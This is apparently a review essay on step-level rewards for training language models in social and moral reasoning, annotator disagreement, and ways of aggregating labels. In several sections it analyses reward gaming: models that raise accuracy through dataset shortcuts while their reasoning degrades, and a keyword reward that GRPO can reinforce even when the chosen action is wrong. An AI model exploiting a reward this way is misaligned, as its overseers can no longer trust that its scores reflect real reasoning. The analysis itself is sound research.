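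They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. On a dataset with such shortcuts, its accuracy rose from 62.0 to 94.3 percent, but the logical consistency of its reasoning, as rated by judge models, fell from 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10. On OpenToM, where the search found no shortcuts, accuracy rose from 46.4 to 89.1 percent and the consistency rating rose from 4.2 to 8.3. Training on questions without detected shortcuts therefore improved the reasoning considerably, with no reward for any particular form of reasoning.

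Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the traces contained useful reasoning. They removed the final answers and gave the traces to the untrained model, whose accuracy on OpenToM rose from 46.4 to 74.7 percent. A trace can imply its answer without stating it, so this test doesn't rule out backfilling, but it is more direct than counting mentions of options.

Their models often confused the person whose mind a question concerns with the person or thing being thought about, so in an additional experiment they rewarded the model for distinguishing the two. In the question "Does Joseph think that Sergio thinks the banana is still in the cupboard?", the first level is Joseph's mind, with Sergio as its target, and the second is Sergio's mind, with the banana as its target. The model received an extra reward of 1 only if it labeled both roles correctly at every level.

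Accuracy rose from 89.14 to 90.56 percent on OpenToM and from 90.00 to 91.92 percent on ToMATO, a set of questions about conversations. The gains are small, but the reward is better grounded than Social-R1's. The correct labels follow from the wording of the question, so two careful readers should agree on them, and the reward doesn't prescribe how the model reasons about the content of the question.

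### One moral framework at a time

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) apply a prescribed form of reasoning to moral choices. They train a separate model for each of three frameworks: utilitarianism, deontological ethics (which concerns duties and absolute prohibitions), and virtue ethics (which concerns what an action shows about a person's character).

The scenarios come from an existing collection of 680 dilemmas on which human annotators disagreed. Each offers two actions. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every dilemma under each framework and chose an action, and its choices became the labels. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will. The label is to kill him under the utilitarian framework and to refuse under the other two.

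The reward has two parts:

- *Action*: +3 if the model chooses the action labelled for its framework, −1 if it chooses the other and −3 if its choice is unclear.
- *Keywords*: 0.3 for each word from the framework's list that appears in the reasoning, up to 2.0.

The project page for *MoralReason* gives "utility", "duty" and "virtue" as examples of such words.

An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the three frameworks didn't all agree. They trained on 119 and tested on another 50, with a prompt that didn't mention any framework. The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training for virtue ethics didn't improve the starting score of 0.586.

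These scores aren't shares of decisions. The paper first calculates how often the model's choices match each framework, then converts the three results so that they add up to 1:

score for f = exp(s_f/τ) / (sum of exp(s/τ) over the three frameworks),

where s_f is the share of matching choices and τ is a setting whose value the main text doesn't give. Suppose a model matches the utilitarian labels 80 percent of the time and each of the others 40 percent. Its utilitarian score is 0.96 if τ is 0.1 and 0.79 if τ is 0.2. The researchers also picked the best point in each training run using the same 50 test dilemmas. This flatters the deontological result in particular, since that score peaked halfway through training and then declined.

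The models clearly changed their choices on new dilemmas, but they may not have learned a moral framework. Across the full collection, the first action matches the deontological label in 74.7 percent of dilemmas and the utilitarian label in 58.5 percent, so the utilitarian choice must be the second action in at least about 64 percent of the 171 dilemmas used here. If the prompts keep that order, as the paper's example does, a model could raise its utilitarian score considerably by learning to pick the second option. It could also learn to pick the more drastic action, such as killing the soldier or assisting a suicide. Shuffling the order would test whether the model relies on position, and adding dilemmas in which the utilitarian choice is to hold back would test whether it favors drastic actions.

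The labels are also open to dispute. A utilitarian might well prefer to take the soldier prisoner, or think that armies do more harm in the long run if they kill the wounded. Kierans and colleagues' objection about applying theories to particular cases holds here too.

### What a keyword reward teaches

An and Du argue that the keyword reward can't lead to superficial alignment, because the cap stops it from making up for a wrong action. This holds across a whole group of attempts, since a wrong action can earn at most −1 + 2 = 1 and a right one earns at least 3.

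But their training algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt only with the others at the same dilemma, four at a time. If all four choose the same action, the action reward is the same for all of them and makes no difference. Suppose the four traces contain 1, 2, 4 and 7 keywords:

| Keywords | Reward if all four are right | Reward if all four are wrong | Difference from the group average |
|---|---|---|---|
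| 1 | 3.3 | −0.7 | −0.73 |
| 2 | 3.6 | −0.4 | −0.43 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 0.2 | +0.18 |
| 7 | 5.0 | 1.0 | +0.98 |

The last column is identical in both cases, so training reinforces the attempt with the most keywords even when it chose the wrong action. As a model's choices become more consistent, groups in which every attempt chooses the same action become more common, and more of what the model learns comes from keywords.

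A keyword is also weak evidence of the reasoning around it. In the case of the nurse who promised to keep a diagnosis secret, "I gave him my word, so I can't tell her" is a deontological argument that doesn't contain the word "duty". A reward for that word would favour "Duty is beside the point here", even though that sentence dismisses duty.

The keyword reward may still have helped early in training by giving the model some feedback before it chose well, which is one of An and Du's reasons for including it. They don't report a run without it, so its contribution is unknown. They suggest replacing it with a measure that accounts for meaning, but that would bring back the problem of finding a reliable judge.

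### Moral reasoning under pressure

Testing a trained model under pressure can show whether such rewards change more than its vocabulary. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, rewarded models according to a judge model's ratings of their moral reasoning, then instructed them to take on personas that disregard ethics. The trained models held to ethical choices better than untrained ones, most clearly in the largest model tested. Random rewards did not produce this improvement, so the content of the ratings evidently mattered. In the main comparison, however, rewarding moral actions worked about as well as rewarding moral reasoning.

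The largest model's accuracy on an ordinary test of ethical judgement also fell, from 78.0 to 66.5 percent. Singh did not validate the judge against people, and acknowledges that the models may have moved towards the judge's moral views. He also suspects that small models learn moral language more easily than moral behaviour. That would be a concern for MoralReason, whose model has only 4 billion parameters.

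### One form or many

Prescribing a form has practical advantages. A judge can more easily decide whether a trace infers a character's beliefs before answering than whether it is good social reasoning in general. Developers can also teach a form with little data, as Social-R1 did with 700 questions. Anyone can read the underlying theory and object to it. And a procedure may be most useful to models that don't yet have a good one, which would explain why the reasoning rewards helped the smaller Social-R1 model more.

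People reason well in many different ways. Elimination is a good way to answer the question about Grimmo, and arguably a more honest one than supposing that there is wind underground. Social-R1 instructs its judge to deduct points for returning to an earlier stage, but returning can be a sign of care. If the person who missed a promotion says "I'm fine about it", a friend may at first take this at face value. When the person later mentions that they've stopped speaking to their manager, the friend should go back and reinterpret the first remark.

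Moral reasoning often moves back and forth too. The nurse might begin with the principle that promises must be kept, find that it leaves the daughter in danger, and revise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* treats how people should weigh conflicting considerations as one of its central questions, and says that empirical research on how people reason has not yet changed the norms of moral reasoning. A psychological theory of the stages people go through is therefore a weak basis for prescribing those stages.

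It seems reasonable to prescribe a step when a correct answer depends on it. The role labels are an example, because nobody can work out what Joseph thinks Sergio believes without distinguishing between the two. The order of Social-R1's stages has no such justification. Developers could test the order by collecting good answers from people who reasoned freely and scoring their reasoning with the stage judge. If much of that reasoning scored badly, the reward would be discouraging good reasoning.

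Moral frameworks have no equivalent check, because people disagree about which answers are good. MoralReason at least makes the choice of framework explicit, so a developer who trains a utilitarian model knows that it is utilitarian. But a nurse who asks that model for advice may not know this, because the model learns to apply the framework without being told to.

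## How often annotators disagree about steps, and why

Whatever standard a developer sets for a good step, annotators who apply it to the same step often disagree. They disagree even on ordinary factual questions, where moral views play no part.

### Five annotators for every step

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, created REVEAL, a dataset for testing programs that check reasoning. Three language models of the time answered questions that take several steps, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Three of the four question collections have known answers, and the fourth asks for rough estimates like this one. Each sentence of an answer counted as a step, and five annotators labelled it for:

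- *relevance*: whether the step helps to answer the question;
- *type*: whether it states a fact that needs a source (an attribution step), draws an inference from earlier steps (a logical step), or does both;
- *attribution*: whether a given Wikipedia paragraph fully supports the fact, partially supports it, contradicts it or leaves it unsupported;
- *logic*: whether the inference follows from the earlier steps, assuming their facts are right.

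Suppose an answer lists the population of Texas as 39.53 million and that of California as 39.24 million, then concludes that Texas has more people. The conclusion follows from these figures, but the figure for Texas is wrong.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for attribution steps and 0.46 for logical steps, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Raw agreement would look better because alpha discounts the agreement expected by chance. About 87.5 percent of the logical steps in the main dataset were correct, so two annotators labelling at random in those proportions would disagree 2 × 0.875 × 0.125 = 22 percent of the time. An alpha of 0.46 then implies that annotators actually disagreed on about 0.54 × 22 = 12 percent of logical steps.

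Jacovi and colleagues treated a step as indecisive if no label received at least three of the five votes. They set aside every answer with at least one indecisive step, which was 18 percent of answers. Only about 6 percent of steps were indecisive (8 percent of attribution steps and 3 percent of logical ones), but each answer had three or four steps. If the 6 percent rate applied independently to each step of a 20-step answer, 71 percent of such answers would contain at least one indecisive step.

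### What divided the annotators

The annotators wrote a reason for every label, so the researchers could look for the causes of disagreement. In 26 percent of the indecisive attribution steps, some annotators applied general knowledge that others did not. For example, they disagreed about whether a paragraph describing an animal's prey supports calling the animal a predator. Another 24 percent involved the boundaries between labels, mainly whether a paragraph supported a claim partially or not at all.

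Logical steps caused different problems. Calculations or unit conversions that were hard to check were a factor in 42 percent of the indecisive logical steps, and unclear references in 31 percent. In 29 percent, an earlier step contained a bad inference, and annotators may have struggled to judge the later step separately.

Some annotators also seem to have disagreed about what they were judging. With two verdicts and five votes, one verdict always gets at least three, so a logical step could be indecisive only if some annotators didn't judge its logic, perhaps because they took the step for a factual claim.

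Jacovi and colleagues expected annotators to disagree less if they knew the subject and had clearer guidance on general knowledge and label boundaries. But the researchers had already revised the task over three pilot rounds, so they had probably made the easiest improvements.

Agreement can be much higher when the question is narrower. In *GRACE* (2026), pairs of annotators checked whether each step was faithful to a provided source text. Their kappa was 0.82, even though the researchers had picked reasoning traces on which AI judges disagreed. It fell to 0.75 when the annotators also had to name the type of error.

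Annotators find it harder to agree on steps that combine several findings. *BrainTRACE* (2026) breaks the interpretation of brain scans into six steps, and two reviewers rated models' work on them from 1 to 5. Weighted kappa, which treats near misses as partial agreement, was between 0.65 and 0.94 for the first five steps but only 0.31 for the last, which combines the earlier findings. The comparison covered 60 steps in all, so the figure for any one kind of step is rough.

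### Marking law exams

Law exams have no conventional answer key, since a good answer is a long argument and more than one conclusion may be defensible. They are a useful comparison because universities and examining boards have tried for decades to mark them consistently. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews the research on how people and language models mark them.

In a 1968 study, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of variation in the grades that comes from the essays and not from the markers. The reliability of the average of all 17 was 0.96. The second figure sounds like near-perfect agreement, but it follows from the first by a standard formula for averaging k markers:

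reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 17 × 0.58 / (1 + 16 × 0.58) = 0.96.

Another panel of 17 would therefore produce nearly the same averages, even though individual professors often disagreed.

German markers disagreed widely even when they had a model solution. When 15 or 16 of them marked each of 15 mock-exam scripts without a scheme for allocating points, the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale of 0 to 18. In a separate comparison, such a scheme reduced the spread by 44%, from 5.25 points among markers without one to 2.94 among markers with one.

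According to Nagl, rubrics work best when experts write them for the particular task and markers get example answers or training. Even then, some markers are stricter than others, and markers read the same criterion differently. One study found that shared criteria made law marking consistent only when markers also met to compare their judgements.

A rubric can also hide differences that markers would otherwise notice. In one benchmark that Nagl describes, practising lawyers judged answers that a model had written at three levels of quality. Their judgements correlated with the intended order at 0.91 when they compared answers in pairs, but at only 0.15 when they scored answers with a rubric. This may be an extreme case, because the quality levels were artificial and nobody had tested the rubrics on graded answers beforehand.

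Law examiners also have to decide how to mark steps that follow from an earlier mistake. A candidate may decide one question wrongly and then reason correctly from that decision. German law forbids examiners from penalising the same error twice but leaves them to judge how much the later reasoning still suffers from it, so two examiners can follow the rule and still give different marks.

### Which criteria divide judges

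*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for scoring with rubrics, provides figures for different kinds of criterion. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, judged reports by three AI research assistants against 931 yes-or-no criteria. They disagreed on 600 of 2,793 verdicts, or 21.5 percent (kappa 0.53).

Judges disagreed 27.9 percent of the time on criteria that ask for critical analysis, such as an assessment of a method's strengths and limitations. The rate for all other criteria works out to 20.0 percent. Criteria about quantities had a higher rate than either, 36.7 percent, but from only 30 verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keyword, and they caution that the pattern doesn't show that rewording the criteria would help.

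Much of the disagreement may come from Claude being stricter than Gemini, since Gemini accepted what Claude rejected in 452 of the 600 cases. The judges also agreed least about the strongest assistant's reports (kappa 0.40) and most about the weakest assistant's (0.65). This is a problem for training because, as a model improves, its judge increasingly has to choose between good answers.

Among human annotators, disagreement may depend less on the kind of criterion than on the case. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. Which of the 34 criteria they were applying explained only 4 to 7 percent of the variation in disagreement. Differences in how lenient individual physicians were explained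 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts.

Most of the variation was specific to the case, and Borgohain and Mariathas call the limit on agreement "largely structural". That is a strong conclusion to draw from unexplained variation, which includes physicians' careless readings as well as their considered differences of opinion.

### Agreement that comes from the form

High agreement can also be misleading. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three language models score writing tasks. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the average correlation between their scores was about 0.24. When all three had to use the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity), the correlation rose to about 0.62, although each judge still wrote its own criteria under them. Sharing the full rubric did not consistently raise it further.

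Song and colleagues conclude that rubric structure accounts for 62 percent of the agreement. The figure appears to be the increase in correlation divided by the new correlation, 0.38/0.62. Judges with different rubrics are partly answering different questions, and giving them the same question is a legitimate way to make their answers comparable, so the figure doesn't mean that 62 percent of the agreement is false.

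But shared headings can also hide disagreement about what matters most. Suppose two judges score replies under five headings and average the results. Their scores for style, structure, language and creativity are identical, but their scores for content are uncorrelated. If the scores under each heading have the same variance and are independent of the scores under the other headings, the correlation between the two judges' averages is 4/5 = 0.80. A developer who saw only that figure would think the judges agreed well and would not know that they had no agreement about the quality of the content.

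Judges can also agree because they all overlook the same thing. In one task, the judges gave an investor pitch for a Chinese tutoring company more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and confident projections. None of them mentioned that China had restricted for-profit school tutoring in 2021, which made the business model unworkable. Song and colleagues then had each judge recall relevant knowledge and write its own rubric before scoring. This improved two of the judges and so reduced agreement, with Claude's score falling to 6.5 and GPT's to 3.7 while Gemini still gave 9.9.

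Across the tasks, this procedure usually lowered agreement. The researchers take this as evidence that the earlier agreement was shallow, but the judges had also stopped using a common rubric, which would lower agreement by itself.

Agreement also depends on the level at which researchers measure it. The judges' rankings of 32 models correlated at 0.99, while their scores for individual pieces of writing correlated at 0.72. A step-level reward needs agreement on individual steps, which are smaller still. Even high agreement on individual verdicts may not show whether the judges would have chosen the same criteria. *MoReBench*'s kappa, for example, doesn't measure this.

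### One label, four reasons

Labels alone don't reveal why annotators agree or disagree. Take the nurse who promised a dying patient to keep his diagnosis from his daughter, and suppose that a model's reasoning includes the step "Her health outweighs the promise, so the nurse should tell her." Four annotators might all mark it as bad:

| The annotator's reason | Cause | What could change the label |
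|---|---|---|
| Missed that the daughter may have inherited the disease | Error | Rereading the case |
| Thinks a claim with no stated reason should count as bad, which the instructions don't settle | Vague instructions | A rule about unsupported claims |
| Thinks a step this early should list considerations, not decide | Idea of what a step is for | A definition of what each step should do |
| Thinks the nurse must keep the promise | Values | Possibly a moral argument, but not a clearer definition |

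An agreement coefficient would count this as complete agreement. If a fifth annotator marked the step as good, the coefficient would count four identical disagreements, although only the last is about morality.

### Errors and vague instructions

Training annotators and checking their work reduce disagreement most when it comes from errors. In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), eight annotators judged steps for relevance, consistency and correct arithmetic. Their agreement varied widely, even on arithmetic, after the researchers had clarified the guidelines. The paper suggests that the annotators had different reasoning styles. That is plausible for relevance, but a sum is either right or wrong, so at least some of the disagreement about arithmetic was probably error. Using a calculator or checking the step again would remove most of those errors.

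Clearer instructions can greatly improve agreement when the existing ones leave a gap. Nagl describes a study in which three Thai examiners marked bar-exam essays under an official regulation. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.36 overall but 0.75 on points the regulation explicitly covered. The study used only 15 answers, and the points the regulation covered may also have been easier.

Annotators can disagree because the case is unclear, even when the instructions are clear. In the HealthBench data, missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of a split between physicians by 2.55. If physicians split on 20 percent of clear cases, they would split on about 39 percent of unclear ones. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect, perhaps because physicians can agree that an answer should mention the uncertainty. Developers can therefore reduce some disagreement by supplying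 missing facts, such as the patient's age or what the nurse promised. The benefit is limited because missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3 percent of the variation.

### What a step is for

Careful annotators with the same facts can still disagree about what a step is supposed to do. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), annotators sorted the sentences of reasoning traces into eight types. When a sentence proposed using the midpoint formula to find a point's coordinates, one annotator called it reasoning and another called it planning.

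Both descriptions fit, because the sentence contains a conclusion about which formula applies and a plan for what to do next. But the choice between them affects how a judge should score the sentence. If the formula applies but doesn't help with the problem, the sentence is a valid inference but a poor plan, so the first annotator could reasonably reward it when the second doesn't.

Guidelines can remove this kind of disagreement by setting a rule, such as counting any sentence that announces a method as planning. The annotators' labels would then match, but the higher agreement would not be evidence that the rule is a good one. In advice, a similar rule would have to classify "Have you asked your manager why?" as either gathering information or comforting the person, though it may be meant to do both.

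### Different values

The clearest evidence of disagreement about values comes from mental health. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented user messages. The psychiatrists had similar training and used the same calibrated rubric, with eight factors and five-point scales. Their intraclass correlation (ICC) ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors, below the usual minimum of 0.40. On one factor, alpha was −0.203, which means they agreed less than expected by chance.

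The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies concerning suicide and self-harm. Some consistently gave higher ratings than others, and their average ratings differed by up to 1.69 points. In interviews, they described three approaches: one prioritizes safety, another keeping the person engaged, and the third the person's culture. For example, a user might hint at suicidal thoughts and the reply might immediately give a crisis number. A psychiatrist who puts safety first may rate this reply highly, while one who wants to keep the person talking may think it ends the conversation too soon, even though both have understood the reply and the rubric.

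Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each approach is. Some of their disagreement may also come from the rubric, since the study found that they relied on an overall sense of risk and did not clearly separate its eight factors. Defining the factors more precisely might bring the ratings closer together, but it wouldn't settle how directive a chatbot should be with someone in danger.

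Clinicians can agree about the same subject under a different rubric. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), licensed clinicians rated how chatbots detected and responded to suicide risk, and their ratings were usually consistent. One likely reason is that the rubric defines safe behaviour, so the clinicians only had to decide whether a chatbot met the definition. They could agree on that even if some of them would have defined safe behaviour differently.

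More training can remove most errors, and clearer guidelines can fill gaps in the instructions. Guidelines can also impose one idea of what a step is for, or one set of values, but their writers then make that choice for everyone else. To measure how much of each kind of disagreement a dataset contains, developers could clarify the rules, show annotators one another's written reasons and ask them to label the same steps again. Annotators who had made a mistake would mostly correct it. Some might give in to the majority, so developers would need to ask annotators why they had changed their labels.

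## How to combine conflicting judgements about steps

Annotators still disagree about some steps after clearer rules and a second reading, but training a reward model still requires labels. The usual method is to take a majority vote on each step. Because the steps of an argument depend on one another, the majority verdicts can contradict each other even when every annotator reasons perfectly.

### A majority for both premises and against the conclusion

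In a variant of the nurse's case, she only nodded when the patient asked her to keep his diagnosis secret. Three annotators judge three steps in a model's reasoning about this case. They all accept that she should keep the secret if and only if she made a promise and it outweighs the harm to the daughter.

| Annotator | A promise was made | The promise outweighs the harm | So it should be kept |
|---|---|---|---|
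| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Carla thinks a real promise would outweigh the harm, but she doesn't count a nod as a promise. The majority's row is inconsistent even though each annotator's row is consistent.

Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts, where three judges may have to decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it. If three annotators each accept each premise with probability 0.7, independently of one another, the pattern occurs about 13 percent of the time.

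Now suppose a developer uses the majority's labels for the premises as step rewards and the majority's verdict as the outcome reward. Three possible traces would score as follows:

| Trace | Average for the premises | Outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She promised, and the promise outweighs the harm, so she should keep it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| She promised, but the promise doesn't outweigh the harm, so she should tell the daughter | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
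| She promised, and the promise outweighs the harm, so she should tell the daughter | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first trace scores higher than the second on step rewards but lower on the outcome reward. Adding the two rewards makes matters worse, because the third trace then gets the highest total, even though it contradicts itself and no annotator would accept it. Scoring the final inference as a further step would help only partly, because the third trace would then tie with the second at 1.67.

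### The general theorem

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. They consider two or more people who say yes or no to at least two independent claims and to the combined claim that both are true. Each person has a view on every claim, never accepts both a claim and its negation, and accepts whatever follows from the claims they accept. The theorem concerns rules that turn these individual judgements into group judgements and meet three conditions:

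- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of such judgements.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which person holds which set of judgements.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgement on a claim depends only on the individual judgements about that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

No rule that meets all three conditions can guarantee group judgements that are as complete and logical as the individual ones.

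The table above proves this for three people. Exactly two annotators accept that there was a promise, two accept that it outweighs the harm, and two deny that the nurse should keep it. Anonymity and systematicity therefore require the rule to accept all three of these judgements or reject all three. Accepting them all is a contradiction, and rejecting them all means holding that the nurse should keep a promise she never made.

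*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) gives a simple test for when majority voting can produce inconsistent judgements. This can happen whenever the claims being judged include three or more that can't all be true together, although any smaller selection of them could be. Two premises and the denial of their conclusion form such a set, so the risk applies to most arguments but not to unconnected steps.

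A developer can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the conditions. For example, the developer can take votes only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, which in the example means keeping the promise. This preserves the link between reasons and verdict but can produce a verdict that everyone rejects. In List and Pettit's example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure. Majorities accept that the danger is serious, that the measure would work and that the loss is bearable. Yet each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice.

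People may also disagree about which claims are the premises. Somebody who is certain the daughter must know could reason backwards and conclude that the promise can't outweigh the harm. Voting on premises also rewards insincerity, because Carla could get the verdict she wants by pretending to think a promise would not outweigh the harm.

If annotators vote only on the conclusion, the result is to tell the daughter, but the steps get no labels. Requiring a larger majority for each claim is safer. If the largest set of claims that conflict in this way has k members, a threshold of more than (k − 1)/k of the votes rules out contradictions, because all k claims could pass only if at least one person accepted the whole set. In the example k is 3, so a claim needs more than two thirds of the votes. With three annotators the vote must be unanimous, and no claim passes. If a conclusion depended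 on nine premises, each claim would need more than 90 percent of the votes.

Another method picks the consistent set of labels that differs least from the annotators' own. Here it produces a three-way tie, because each annotator's row differs from the other two in four places in total.

Majority voting does work if we can order the annotators so that, for every step, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The majority's labels then match the middle annotator's. Such an order may exist when opinions differ along a single dimension, but Ben and Carla reject the conclusion for unrelated reasons.

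### Options for a single disputed step

Suppose ten annotators label the step "her health outweighs the promise", and six call it good and four bad. A developer has at least five options:

| Option | What training receives | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "good" | a label for every step | the four dissenting labels |
| Dropping disputed steps | no label | cleaner labels on average | most of what the data contains about contested values |
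| Full distribution | 0.6 | the size of the split | who disagreed, and why |
| Separate groups | a label from each group | distinct points of view | simplicity, and accuracy for small groups |
| Withholding the reward | no reward on this point | rewards for other points | guidance on this point |

The classic argument for majority voting comes from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If three annotators are each right 70 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 78 percent of the time. With five annotators, the figure is 84 percent. This is a good reason to use majority votes on factual steps, such as whether a disease is hereditary, but it doesn't apply to contested moral steps, because the calculation requires a right answer.

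Perspectivist researchers treat differences between annotators' labels as information worth keeping. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, point out that an annotator whose labels are far from the average may be the one who knows most about the case, for instance because they belong to the community the text is about. A majority vote discards that person's label along with the careless ones. The paper also cites evidence that combined labels agree disproportionately with those of white annotators.

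But keeping every label would also keep the careless ones. Fleisig and colleagues suggest catching these by means other than disagreement, such as giving annotators the same item twice or including items with an obvious answer. They also want developers to state openly how much disagreement is acceptable. A picture of a painted bird can reasonably be labelled "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Somebody has to decide which labels are reasonable for a moral step.

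The simplest perspectivist method is to train on the distribution of labels. The usual loss for a process reward model still works if y is the share of annotators who call the step good:

−[0.6 log r + 0.4 log(1 − r)].

This is smallest when the score r is 0.6, whereas a majority label would push the score towards 1. Using the shares also avoids the contradiction in the nurse's case. Two thirds of the annotators accept each premise and one third accepts the conclusion, and these shares conflict only if each is rounded to yes or no.

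However, a score of 0.6 could mean that six of ten annotators are certain the step is good, or that all ten are slightly in favour. The distribution also has little effect if a developer trains a language model to maximise the score. If a step scores 0.6 and its opposite 0.4, the model learns to write the first every time, much as it would under a majority vote.

### Filtering by agreement: DC-W2S

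Dropping disputed steps is common when the labels are cheap and noisy. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) does this for a process reward model in biology. One example question is whether suppressing one gene in a certain type of cell affects another. Language models supply all the labels. A judge model assesses each step under three prompts, and other models add labels from sampled continuations, as in Math-Shepherd.

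The reliability of a step's label is one minus the variance of the individual labels. If a share p of the labels is "good", this equals 1 − p(1 − p). For four labels:

- a 3–1 split gives 1 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.8125;
- a 2–2 split gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Complete agreement gives 1, and no split can score below 0.75, so the numbers aren't percentages of reliability in the ordinary sense.

The formula depends only on the number of labels of each kind. Suppose three of four annotators approve the step "the nurse should tell the daughter". The fourth might reject it because they missed that the disease may be hereditary, or because they understood everything and believe that the nurse must keep her word. The score is 0.8125 either way. If all four had missed that fact and rejected the step, the score would be 1.

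Chan and colleagues add a second measure, the average reliability of the 20 most similar steps, and use the two measures to sort steps into four groups. About 62 percent of the labels scored high on both measures. A model trained only on those labels had an F1 score of about 64 percent on a type of cell it hadn't seen in training, almost the same as a model trained on all the labels.

The second measure might help to tell mistakes from disputes. If judgements split on one step but agree on similar steps, the split looks like a mistake. If they split on the similar steps too, the subject itself may be difficult or contested. But Chan and colleagues consider steps that score low on both measures the main candidates for removal, and in moral reasoning these would include many of the real disputes. Even in biology, they suspect that some of these steps are "*hard* rather than incorrect".

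Their theoretical analysis also treats reliability as the probability that the combined label is correct. That makes sense in biology, where a gene either responds or doesn't. But a contested step has no agreed correct label, so there is no such probability to estimate.

### Withholding an unreliable reward: RAR²

A developer can also keep all the criteria and withhold the reward for any that prove unreliable during training. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with rubrics. It scores whole answers, but a developer could apply the same idea to alternative versions of a step.

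For each prompt, the model in training writes 16 answers. A judge model checks every answer against every criterion five times. If q is the chance that the judge passes a particular answer on one criterion, the variance of the verdicts has two parts:

total variance = variance of q between answers + average of q(1 − q).

The first part, B, reflects stable differences between answers. The second, W, reflects the judge's inconsistency about the same answer. Averaging five verdicts divides W by five, so the reliability of the average is

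B / (B + W/5).

Suppose four answers to the nurse receive these numbers of passes out of five:

| Criterion | Passes for the four answers | Spread of the averages | W/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions that the disease may be hereditary | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Gives the promise due weight | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The judge scores each answer the same way every time on the first criterion, so its estimated reliability is 1. On the second criterion, the answers' average scores differ by less than we would expect from the judge's inconsistency alone, so the estimated reliability is 0.

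Such simple estimates are unstable even with 16 answers. Yin and colleagues therefore use a statistical model to calculate the probability that a criterion's reliability is at least one half. They keep the criterion if that probability is at least 0.55 and otherwise ignore it for all 16 answers. They always keep criteria with a weight of 8 or more, whether positive or negative, and criteria with too little evidence to judge.

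On PRBench, a set of finance and law tasks with rubrics written by experts, a small model trained with the method scored 43.0 percent on the ordinary tasks and 20.8 percent on the hard ones, compared with 39.6 and 18.7 percent when trained on all the criteria. In a blind comparison on 100 tasks, experts preferred the new model's answer 79 times and the other model's 18 times. But the threshold matters a great deal. Raising it from 0.55 to 0.70 removed about 12 percent of the criteria and made results slightly worse than with no filter.

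The paper also reports that, depending on the judge model, the filtered reward matched experts' judgements on 95.9 to 98.2 percent of PRBench items, and the unfiltered reward on 72.2 to 82.9 percent. The comparison is not quite fair, because experts could label an item "pass", "fail" or "drop" when assessing the filtered reward, but only "pass" or "fail" when assessing the unfiltered one.

Dropping criteria can't account for the whole improvement either. With one judge, confusions between pass and fail fell from 27.8 to 1.8 percent of items, although the filter dropped only about 15 percent. Even if every dropped item had been an error, roughly 13 percent of the original items would still have been wrong. Perhaps the judge's verdicts or the experts' labels changed between the two comparisons, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

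The main limitation for contested steps is that all five verdicts come from the same judge model. If that model always ranks promises above health, its verdicts will be stable and the criterion will stay in the reward, however much people disagree. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their formula measures "reproducibility rather than correctness". In one of their tests, removing the randomness from the judge made its verdicts more stable but lowered its agreement with experts by more than 15 percent.

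The method could detect disputes if the five verdicts came from five people, or from judges with different moral views. Their disagreement would then count as W, and the filter would withhold the reward where W was large compared with the differences between answers.

Withholding a reward still isn't neutral, because the remaining criteria count for more. Suppose three criteria have weights of 3, 3 and 2, and the filter removes one of those weighted 3. The other then supplies 3/5 of the reward instead of 3/8. Training would put more emphasis on points people already agree on, such as mentioning that the disease may be hereditary, and would give the model no guidance on how to weigh the promise.

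### Modelling groups of annotators

Training a separate model for each annotator would preserve every point of view, but many annotators label too few items for this. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) instead group annotators who tend to agree. They measure each pair's agreement on the items both have labelled, using Cohen's kappa where each item has a single label. A clustering algorithm then sorts the annotators into groups, usually three. Each group gets its own combined labels, and a model learns to predict them. The method needs no information about the annotators' backgrounds, which is useful because demographic differences explain only part of the disagreement, as Fleisig and colleagues note.

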